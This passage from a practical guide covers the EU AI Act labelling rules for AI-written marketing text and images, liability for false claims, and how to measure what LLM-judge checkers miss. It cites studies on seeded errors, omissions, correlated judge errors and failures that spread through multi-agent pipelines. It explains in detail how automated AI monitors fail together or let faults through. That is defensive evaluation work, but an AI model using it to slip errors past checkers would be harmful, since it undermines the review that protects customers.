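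Sampling also has limited value here, because the exception applies only to text that has itself been reviewed. Suppose 200 of the retailer's new descriptions make sustainability claims, the retailer treats them all as subject to the labelling rule, and a qualified person checks a random 20. The sample may give a useful estimate of the fault rate, but the other 180 descriptions still need labels.

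If AI changes the substance of the text after the reviewer approves it, the exception no longer applies. Suppose the reviewer approves "The outer fabric is 60 percent recycled polyester" and the publishing agent then shortens it to "Made from recycled polyester". The shorter claim is broader, so the retailer must label the text or have a person review it again.

The easiest precaution is to do all the shortening and formatting before the review. The company can then lock the approved text and use a fixed rule to compare it with the version about to be published, stopping publication if any words differ. The European Commission accepts an AI-supported translation of an article as reviewed when a person has reviewed the translation itself, so a retailer's approval of the English text may not cover the German one.

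Images, audio and video follow a different rule. A company must label a "deep fake", which the Act defines as AI-generated or altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Objects include consumer goods, and the European Commission gives the example of an AI-generated product image that could mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use. An advert that shows a real product against an AI-generated background is not a deep fake, as long as it does not mislead people about the product.

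The exception for human review applies only to text. If an AI-generated picture shows the rain jacket with sealed seams that the real jacket lacks, the picture needs a label even if an editor has approved it. The label does not make a misleading advert lawful, so the retailer should replace the picture.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission wrote them partly to help enforcement authorities apply the Act consistently, so a company that departs from them should be ready to explain why. A company can also sign a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. Following the code is a recognised way to show compliance if the authorities have assessed the code as adequate. Other companies must show by their own means that their review is good enough.

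The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A large retailer with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million, and a small one with a turnover of €20 million could face up to €600,000. The labelling requirement covers only text published on or after 2 August 2026, including text generated before that date.

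### Liability for false claims

Most advertising falls under general consumer law, where legality depends on the claim that reached the customer. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits advertising that is false or likely to deceive the average consumer, if it is also likely to affect a buying decision. A careful company can still break this rule. In *CHS Tour Services v Team4 Travel* (2013), Team4, an Austrian travel agency, had advertised certain hotels in its brochure as exclusively its own on particular dates. The hotels had promised exclusivity by contract but also gave rooms to a competitor. The Court of Justice held that if the brochure met the directive's test for a misleading practice, there was no need to ask whether the agency had also failed to act with professional diligence.

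The outdoor retailer could be in the same position. Suppose the supplier's data sheet wrongly describes the jacket as waterproof, and a reviewer carefully compares the advert with the sheet and approves it. The reviewer compared them correctly, but customers still receive a false claim.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission does not have to prove that an advertiser intended to deceive, but it does expect advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before publishing them. For a waterproof jacket, that basis might be a laboratory test of the fabric and seams. Neither an approval signature nor a favourable verdict from an LLM judge given only the data sheet can replace such a test.

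*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) applied an older form of liability to automated text. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on his ticket. He bought full-price tickets, travelled and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page that set out this policy.

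Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

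The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which depends partly on whether the company took reasonable care to make its statements accurate. The decision therefore does not make a company automatically liable for whatever its AI writes. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken such care, but the airline had given it no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the decision leaves open how much testing or human review would have been enough. It is also a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts. Its most useful lesson for a content pipeline is that a company cannot blame its software as if it were a separate party.

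### What a record of review can do for a defendant

A record of careful review would not have helped Team4 if its brochure was misleading. Such a record can help a company accused of negligence, which depends partly on whether the company took reasonable care. Some criminal laws give a company a complete defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. British food law has such a defence, which could matter to the retailer if it sold the oat bar in Britain with a false "nut free" claim.

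Records also matter when an authority sets a penalty. According to the European Commission, the factors under the AI Act's labelling rules include whether the infringement was negligent or intentional and how far the company cooperated. A company that relies on the exception for reviewed text also needs a way to show that the review happened.

A useful record of human review contains the exact text the reviewer approved, the sources they consulted, the changes made, and the reviewer's name and relevant qualifications. An entry that reads "approved, 14:32" proves little except that somebody clicked a button. The company should store the published version with the record so that anyone can see whether an agent changed the text after approval.

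Records can also count against the company. If one person approved 400 product descriptions in an hour, the log will show an average of nine seconds each, which is good evidence that the review was cursory. Failed tests can be worse. If a publisher released a product despite poor test results, as the Washington Post did with its AI podcasts, a claimant alleging negligence could use those results to argue that the publisher knew of the problem. A company that keeps test results therefore has to act on them, or at least write down a defensible reason for publishing anyway.

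### Questions to put to counsel

The company should ask counsel about each content type separately and name every country where it will publish or file the content. Where the law gives human review any role, counsel should also say whether the reviewer must see every item or may approve a template, which later edits require a new review, and how long the company must keep the records. The company should date the answers and name someone to update them, because a change such as FINRA's proposal could make a mandatory approval optional.

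| Content type | Questions for counsel |
|---|---|
| Product descriptions, adverts and marketing emails | Does an industry rule require someone to approve the text? Which claims concern health, safety or sustainability, and will the company label them or have a person review them? What evidence must it hold before it publishes each claim? |
| Product images and videos | Could the image mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use? Does it need an AI label? Would it be unlawful even with one? |
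| Chatbot answers | Which published policies must the answers match? What testing would count as reasonable care? Can the chatbot recommend a product without triggering an approval rule? |
| Articles, guides and public reports | Does the text inform the public on a matter of public interest? Is the reviewer qualified to judge the subject? Who holds editorial responsibility, and where can readers find that name? |
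| Financial promotions | Does the text recommend or promote anything? How many retail customers will receive it within 30 days? Which registered principal must approve it under the rule now in force? |
| Supplier notices | Could the notice change a contract, place an order or start a deadline? Who has the authority to commit the company? |
| Production records and shipping documents | Do manufacturing, customs or product-safety rules specify who must prepare, check or sign the document? Who is liable for a false entry, and does reasonable care provide a defence? |

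## Measuring what an automated checker misses

Where the law lets a company choose its own checks, an automated checker can replace a person only if it misses few enough of the faults that matter. Developers often report how closely a checker agrees with human reviewers rather than how many faults it misses, but a checker can have high agreement without catching any faults, as the count of Amazon's adverts showed.

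### Why agreement misleads

Suppose 5 percent of the retailer's product descriptions are faulty. A checker that passes every item agrees with an accurate reviewer 95 percent of the time, and its miss rate is 100 percent. A second checker has a miss rate of 20 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. On 1,000 descriptions, its results look like this:

| | Checker passed | Checker flagged | Total |
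|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Sound | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The second checker is clearly useful. About 1.16 percent of the items it passes are faulty (10 of 865), compared with 5 percent before the check. It flags 13.5 percent of the items, and about 30 percent of those are faulty (40 of 135). But it agrees with the reviewer on only 895 items, or 89.5 percent, so a retailer that looked only at agreement would choose the checker that does nothing.

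Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance, solves part of the problem:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the checker would reach by flagging the same share of items at random. For the second checker it is 0.05 × 0.135 + 0.95 × 0.865, or about 83 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. The checker that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, because its observed and chance agreement are both 95 percent.

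Kappa still combines misses and false alarms in one number. A third checker that misses 35 of the 50 faulty items but wrongly flags only 9 sound ones also has a kappa of 0.39. Its miss rate is 70 percent, against 20 percent for the second checker, but the retailer can't tell them apart by kappa alone.

Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports kappa for the LLM judges that assess Sidekick, the company's assistant for online merchants. Repeated changes to the judges' prompts raised kappa from 0.02 to 0.61, against a human baseline of 0.69. A company that wanted to drop human review would still need to know which faults the judges miss.

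A miss rate should also come with a false-alarm rate, because a checker can avoid all misses by flagging everything. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of AI agents' work with patient files and tested six open-weight models as judges. Judges that saw only the task and the agent's final answer missed the 12 most dangerous errors 11 percent of the time, but they also flagged 56 percent of the correct records. When an error left the final answer unchanged, they flagged the faulty record no more often than the correct one.

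Even the right pair of rates can hide a high miss rate for the most serious faults. Suppose 40 of the 50 faulty descriptions contain a wrong specification and 10 leave out a safety warning. If the checker misses 2 of the 40 (5 percent) and 8 of the 10 (80 percent), its overall miss rate is still 20 percent. If the retailer later sells more food and the faults divide evenly between the two kinds, the overall rate rises to about 43 percent, although the checker has not changed. The company should therefore ask for the miss rate for each kind of fault.

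### Building a test set

A test set should start with a random sample of real items. Shopify samples real conversations with merchants instead of trying to anticipate every possible one. At least three product experts then label the conversations against several criteria. For the retailer, a sample like this shows how common each kind of fault is and how often the checker flags descriptions that have no faults.

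Labels should come from the source material, not from old approved text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, wanted to test judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations. They first checked 98 notes by human clinicians against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. If they had used those notes as the answer key, they could have marked a judge's correct answers as wrong. The retailer's existing product pages pose the same risk, so its experts should label each description against the data sheet and, for important claims, the laboratory report or the product itself.

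A random sample rarely contains enough examples of a rare fault to measure how often a checker misses it. If a checker catches all of n faulty items, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the miss rate is below 5 percent therefore takes about 60 examples without a single miss, and showing it is below 1 percent takes about 300. If one product description in 1,000 leaves out a safety warning, a retailer would have to label around 60,000 descriptions to find 60 naturally occurring examples.

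Seeded errors fill this gap. Someone copies a description that the experts have confirmed as sound and plants one fault in the copy. The planted faults should resemble the pipeline's own failures. For the retailer, that could mean deleting "light" from "keeps out light rain", adding a claim about recycled fabric or removing the almond warning. For the manufacturer, it could mean changing a delivery date or using the batch number of another order. The copies must stay outside the publishing system.

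Ghafouri kept the correct original of each faulty record and gave a judge credit only if it flagged the faulty version more often than the original. She also made 60 harmless edits, such as changing the order of fields, to test whether judges reacted to the editing itself. These controls take little effort, and the retailer can copy them by rewording a correct description without changing its meaning.

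Planting an error correctly is difficult. When Fox and colleagues tried to completely remove a fact from a note, 44 percent of the attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. An oat bar description may mention almonds in both the ingredient list and the warning, so deleting only one mention creates a different and perhaps milder error. A second person should confirm that each planted error is present.

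The company also has to decide what counts as catching a fault. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave a rule-based program and LLM judges the same evidence about research claims with planted faults. One judge failed to identify 211 planted faults, but in 127 of those cases it had correctly rejected the claim because of another defect. A reviewer who receives such an item may fix the defect the judge named and release the item with the planted fault still in it. The test should therefore record separately whether the checker flagged the item and whether it identified the right fault.

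Repeated runs matter too, because an LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same text. In Fox and colleagues' main experiment, judges gave the same verdict on the same note across runs 93.2 percent of the time. A fault that a checker catches in two runs out of three should count as one-third missed.

The company then puts the results in a table with a row for each kind of fault, showing the number of examples, the number missed, and whether the examples were natural or seeded. Seeded errors should not count towards the fault rate, since the company chose how many to plant. The company should keep part of the test set away from whoever writes the checker's prompts. Otherwise they will tune the checker to the test examples, and its score will rise faster than its performance on new content.

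### What recent tests found

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that whether a judge sees the source matters more than which model it is. Its tests used three judges, whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of claims to check against documents. The judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. They scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Giving a checker the source may therefore be the cheapest way to improve it. But even at the best of these scores, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate average about 20 percent.

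Ghafouri's judges also improved when they were given the medical system's actual responses as well as the list of the agent's actions. With the same instructions, their false alarms fell from 39 to 7 percent. Adding the agent's own reasoning did not help overall, and it made them worse at spotting values the agent had misreported. A retailer should be cautious about passing the writing agent's explanation to the checker, since a plausible explanation may lead it to accept a mistake. Specialised training did not guarantee better judging either. MedGemma, a medical model, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

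Omissions are much harder for judges to detect than false statements. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge on pairs of notes, one correct and one with a fact removed, added or altered. Counting ties as half, the judges scored the faulty note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when one was removed, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

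In production, there is no correct version of the same note to compare against. When judging single notes, the version of the checker that flagged the most omissions still missed about 58 percent of them, and it flagged 32 percent of the correct notes. Changing the wording, asking for a score instead of a verdict, and combining eight answers did not make any version usable. These judges did not use extended reasoning, so a company that pays for more computation may get better results.

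The method detected more omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one, instead of asking whether anything was missing. One prompt that followed this procedure flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2 percent. A separate pipeline flagged 24.6 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent. Even the prompt missed 63 percent of the notes with omissions, which is far too high a rate for the missing almond warning. For that fault, the retailer would do better with a fixed rule that requires the warning whenever the product record lists a nut risk.

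*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found a similar difference in reports on medical scans. The judges caught most of the planted false findings but undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one. Both studies are medical, and a product description is shorter and simpler than a consultation. But the likely cause, that an omission leaves no words for the judge to examine, applies to any text.

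A checker can also record a fault and still let the item through. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, its automated gate reported no failures, while human review found 23 distinct defects. The LLM judge could detect some of them. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes counted as a failure because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests. The judge's scoring form had no category for half of the 30 kinds of problem that people had confirmed. The judge recorded 113 of 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents under "brand voice".

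The test conversations deliberately included many difficult cases, so ordinary customers would probably run into fewer of these defects. The wiring fault does not depend on that mix. A judge that works when tested separately may have no effect in the pipeline, so a company should measure the verdict that stops publication and run its test set through the same rules, thresholds and software as live content.

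### Amazon's advert checker

The Amazon study by Liu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to get a miss rate from a published evaluation. Their advert-writing system, MarketingFM, usually writes 12 headlines and three descriptions for each keyword. Its checker, AutoEval-Main, first applies fixed rules that reject banned words such as "sale", unsafe language, and adverts too similar to others for the same keyword. An LLM judge then uses the keyword and product data to score each remaining advert from 0 to 5 for relevance and for generalisation (not being too narrow for the search). An advert passes if both scores reach their thresholds.

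The checker's 89.57 percent agreement with human reviewers corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.16. In the earlier count, the checker passed about 55 percent of the adverts that people rejected, which is its miss rate. The paper's "false positive rate" of 1.53 percent is much lower because it gives those misses as a share of all adverts.

Stricter thresholds only partly solve the problem. Raising the relevance threshold from 2 to 4 cut the miss rate (the share of faulty adverts the checker passed) from about 55 to 35 percent, but it raised the false-alarm rate (the share of sound adverts it rejected) from about 9 to 36 percent.

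The results do not show which faults the checker missed. Exaggerated claims accounted for 13.92 percent of the human rejections, or about 580 adverts. The checker passed roughly 2,300 of the adverts that people rejected, so it could have passed every exaggerated claim or none. This matters to the retailer because falsely advertising a product as waterproof is more serious than publishing a slightly dull headline.

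The human labels are also less reliable than they appear. Liu and colleagues audited a sample of them and found mistakes in 3 percent of the acceptances and 29 percent of the rejections. Weighted by how common each verdict was, the error rate was 3.71 percent, which they took as evidence that the labels were trustworthy. But of the 1,000 adverts in the earlier count, people accepted 972 and rejected 28. If the audit is representative, about 29 of the accepted adverts and 20 of the rejected ones were faulty, so the reviewers passed more faulty adverts than they caught. A low overall error rate can hide this problem, just as high agreement can. These counts are rough because the audit percentages are rounded, but they leave the checker's true miss rate very uncertain.

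AutoEval-Update, the third part of the system, revises the criteria as products and marketing priorities change. It selects a sample of adverts, has people label them, and gives a stronger LLM the cases where the people and the judge disagree. The stronger model looks for the causes of the disagreements and rewrites the judge's prompt. The cycle repeats until the results reach a target or stop improving, and an expert reviews the final prompt. In one example, the new prompt had the judge score adverts on six criteria, including accuracy, so exaggeration got its own score.

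Liu and colleagues simulated this process with existing labels and three ways of choosing the sample. The original prompt agreed with people on 68.39 percent of the adverts. Sampling the judge's most uncertain cases raised agreement to 72.69 percent, while choosing a diverse sample lowered it to 66.89 percent. The diverse sample produced the prompt that wrongly passed the fewest adverts, 13.22 percent of the total compared with 20.69 percent for the original, but that prompt also wrongly rejected about twice as many as the original. A team that wanted to minimize wrong passes would therefore have discarded the best prompt for that purpose if it had ranked the prompts by agreement.

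The stronger model also chose thresholds poorly. Its thresholds gave 51.72 percent agreement, while three sets suggested by experts gave 66.67 to 71.26 percent. Automatic revision can therefore propose criteria, but a person should set the thresholds, and each revised checker's miss rates need to be measured again.

### Recovering the true fault rate

Once a company knows its checker's miss and false-alarm rates, it can estimate how many new items are faulty from the share that the checker flags. The method is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening tests. The flagged share has two parts, the faulty items the checker catches and the sound ones it flags by mistake:

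flagged share = (1 − miss rate) × fault rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fault rate)

Solving for the fault rate gives:

fault rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

In the retailer's case, the estimate is (0.135 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10), or 0.035 / 0.70, which is 5 percent. If the checker flags 17 percent of items a month later, the estimate becomes 0.07 / 0.70, or 10 percent. The flagged share has risen by only 3.5 percentage points, but the estimated fault rate has doubled, and the leftover fault rate has risen from 1.16 to about 2.4 percent.

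The correction requires a checker that flags faulty items more often than sound ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the two rates are close. For example, Fox and colleagues' judge flagged 42.3 percent of the notes with omissions and 32.1 percent of the correct ones. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, which is only 0.102, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimated fault rate by almost ten points.

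The method also fails when the checker flags too few items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction with a model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2 percent, so the study set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the model matched less than 3.2 percent of pairs. For a retailer, a zero would mean that the checker had flagged too few items to support an estimate, not that every description was sound. Zhang and colleagues' silent gate is the extreme case, because it flagged nothing and no correction could recover the 23 defects from that result.

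The two error rates are estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With 200 faulty and 200 sound items in the test set and a very large number of live items, the retailer's estimate of 5 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to about 11 percent. With 1,000 sound items, the interval narrows to about 2 to 8 percent. The sound items have this effect because most live items are sound, and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. The faulty items matter more for estimating the miss rate, so a test set needs plenty of both.

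Having people label a random sample of live items can give a more precise estimate than the correction for the same effort. If experts accurately labelled 1,200 of the retailer's live descriptions, the interval would be about 3.8 to 6.2 percent. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. None of the seven automated judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than direct human evaluation with the same number of labels, although a judge did on an easier benchmark. However, the correction lets a company reuse its test set for every new batch without more labelling.

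That reuse depends on the checker's miss and false-alarm rates staying the same, though the fault rate may change. An alternative, PPI++, starts from the fault rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the difference between the share of live items the checker flags and the share of the sample it flags. It can be more precise, but Lee and colleagues show that this kind of adjustment gives wrong estimates when the labelled sample has a different fault rate from the live items. A test set full of seeded errors is therefore unsuitable for PPI++, but it can work with Rogan-Gladen if the checker misses seeded and natural faults at the same rate. That rate may also differ between kinds of text. When Fox and colleagues applied their benchmark-tested judges to notes from commercial products, none of the benchmark thresholds transferred. The company should compare the miss rates on natural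 and seeded faults and measure both again when its products, its writing agents or the checker's model change.

### When the experts disagree

All these calculations assume that the labels are right. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label the same 80 conversations. They agreed on 72, or 90 percent, with a kappa of 0.61. But one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had found a genuine defect that the other had missed. A majority vote can label a conversation with such a defect "sound", so experts who disagree should compare their evidence before voting.

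Other disagreements come from unclear instructions. When Fox and colleagues asked two AI models to grade how serious missing facts were, the models' agreement (kappa) was 0.177. It was 0.662 with a written rubric, but the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. The retailer's experts might disagree about whether "waterproof" is acceptable for a jacket that keeps out rain for two hours. Once the retailer defines the word by a test result, the experts can label the claim again.

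Some items remain disputed even then, such as a headline that one expert finds lively and another finds exaggerated. They should stay in the test set under a separate label. Suppose the set contains 200 items that at least one expert calls faulty, and the experts still disagree about 20 of them. A checker that passes 10 of the 180 agreed faults and 15 of the 20 disputed items has a miss rate of 5.6 percent on the agreed faults, or 12.5 percent if the disputed items count as faulty. The retailer should report both figures. If its target miss rate for exaggerated headlines is 8 percent, it must define exaggeration before it can say whether the checker meets the target.

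Shopify treats the level of human agreement as the theoretical maximum for its automated judges, and trusts a judge when people cannot easily tell its verdicts from a person's. That is a reasonable target for tone or helpfulness, where expert opinion is the best available standard. It is too lenient for a batch number or a fibre percentage, because a database lookup can be right when all the experts are wrong, and a judge that closely imitates people may also miss the errors they miss. For such claims, the label should come from the record or the laboratory test, and the company should base the permitted miss rate on the harm an error would do, even if its human reviewers cannot meet that rate.

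## Testing whether several checkers fail together

If a checker misses more faults than the company can accept, the company can add a second one. Suppose the retailer's checker misses 20 percent of faulty descriptions. The retailer adds another with the same miss rate and publishes a description only if both pass it. If the two checkers' misses are independent, 4 percent of faulty descriptions (20 percent of 20 percent) will pass both, so the second checker will stop four out of five of the faults that the first one misses.

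The calculation is right only if the checkers miss faults independently, meaning the second checker is as likely to catch a fault the first one missed as any other fault. Two LLM judges that read the same data sheet will rarely meet that condition.

### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of faulty items that all the checkers pass. For two checkers with the same miss rate m, it is:

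joint miss rate = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, measured across faulty items. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same items. With m = 0.20 and r = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 percent, three times the 4 percent expected if the misses were independent. If the checkers have different miss rates, m₁m₂ replaces m², and √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)] replaces m(1 − m).

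For the retailer's 50 faulty descriptions in 1,000, the formula gives these results:

| r | Joint miss rate | Faulty descriptions that both pass | Second checker's miss rate on faults the first one passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 4 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 8 | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 100% |

A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 10 percent of the 950 sound descriptions, independently of the other, reviewers receive about 180 of them instead of 95.

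Researchers often report the effective number of votes for a larger panel, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of checkers and r is their average correlation. Two checkers with r = 0.5 count as about 1.33 independent ones. This number summarises how much evidence a panel provides, but it does not give the joint miss rate.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the 71-model leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. On the 349-model leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different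 companies.

These percentages are not values of r, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. They still matter because an LLM judge without a source has to rely on the answer it would have given, so it tends to pass mistakes it would also have made. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company or family.

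Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favor models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The researchers also measured how similar each judge was to each model, using a score that adjusts for accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Marks rose with similarity (an average correlation of 0.84). Some of this link is justified, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but it remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67 percent for a more accurate Llama model. The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

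More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different developers (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as expected of independent judges. Adjusting for question difficulty, as measured by how weaker models did, barely changed the correlation among the leading models, so hard questions alone do not seem to explain it.

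Adding more judges helps less and less. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, but those people often disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. The retailer would have the same trouble deciding what counts as an error for a disputed word such as "waterproof", but not for a fibre percentage.

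A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because the vote also gave equal weight to weak models, the worst of which scored 57.7 percent.

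At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the models rarely all gave the same wrong answer. But they disagreed on about two-thirds of the questions, so replacing the vote with human review of every disagreement would have required a person to read most of them.

A checker with a different design may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On 84 of the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev, three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. Letting a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and passing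 the rest to an LLM judge saved money but, because of these shared errors, added little accuracy. Many of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters had disagreed, and the raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from unclear criteria, which the company can fix without changing models.

### Dependence that the pipeline adds

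Even two checkers whose models have nothing in common can fail together if they read the same wrong source. Suppose 40 of the retailer's 50 faulty descriptions contradict the supplier's data sheet, and the other 10 repeat a mistake in it. Two checkers compare each description with the sheet. Each misses 2 of the 40, independently of the other, and all 10 of the copied mistakes, so each has a miss rate of 24 percent. Multiplying the miss rates predicts about 3 joint misses, but both checkers pass at least 10, and the correlation between their misses (r) is about 0.8. More checkers reading the same sheet would also pass those 10.

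Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared the effects of errors shared by every agent with those of errors confined to one. They tested six ways of organising agents, with three models from the Qwen family, on questions that require facts from several documents. When every agent received the same false information, the accuracy of the final answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents could often compensate for one agent's false information, but only if their own information was correct.

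A checker can also miss an error because it relies on the same incomplete source as the writer. If both work from a summary that left out the oat bar's almond warning, the checker will find nothing that contradicts the claim "nut free."

The writer's stated reasons are another input that checkers can share, and seeing them made Ghafouri's judges worse at spotting misreported values. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewers could see earlier conclusions and simply confirmed them. This is weaker evidence because the pilot comes from Song's own unreviewed work.

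Errors also become harder to recognise as agents build on them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) had four agents, a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, produce financial reports in sequence, and planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output. In their example, a wrong cost figure becomes a growth rate, then a sentence about supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer, which has no source documents, approves it. In the manufacturer's pipeline, a wrong fabric weight could become a wrong shipment weight and then a statement that the load is within the carrier's limit.

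When GPT-4o judged without the source, it detected 72.0 percent of the planted errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9 percent in the final report. The drop may overstate the problem, because later agents sometimes remove a wrong figure. In a separate run without any checks, about 39 percent of the planted figures did not appear in the final report.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original error. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the error. Typically, one agent formed a false belief about the state of the task and sent it to another, and the system then acted on it. In 90 percent of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, evidence against the error was available but not used. The pipeline therefore has to make a checker compare the claim with the right record, not just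 give it access to that record.

### Making a second check more independent

The most useful change is to give the second checker an original record that the writer did not use. For a waterproof jacket, that means the laboratory report instead of another copy of the supplier's sheet. In the example with 50 faulty descriptions, only a different record could reveal the 10 copied mistakes. The checker should fetch the record itself, because the writing agent may drop a qualifier when passing it on. Checkers can still fail together if the original record is out of date, since a laboratory report about last year's fabric would mislead every checker that read it.

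Fixed rules offer a different kind of independence, because the plausibility of an error doesn't affect whether a number-matching program catches it. Singh and Pawar's detection rates can be used to calculate r between GPT-4o and such a program. In the researcher's output, GPT-4o missed 28.0 percent of the planted errors, the program missed 8.1 percent, and both missed 2.3 percent, as independent checkers would, so r is about 0. In the final report, the three rates were 49.1, 32.9 and 23.7 percent, and r was about 0.32. Part of this rise is probably due to numbers that had disappeared from the report, which neither checker could find. The program's miss rate is also optimistic, because it compared the text with the researcher's output from before the errors were planted, which a live pipeline would not have.

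The same study tried running a number-matching program after every handoff and passing corrections to the next agent. Only 16.2 percent of the planted figures then survived, compared with 58.4 percent when the program ran once at the end. This comparison understates what a final check can do, because the one in the study could report an error but could not correct it or stop the report. A company that holds back flagged items would do better. Still, the first of the three checks after handoffs caught 75.4 percent of the errors and the last caught 10.7 percent, so figures are easiest to check when an agent first copies them from the record. Corrections also need checking, because in about a third of the cases that the program caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one did not replace it.

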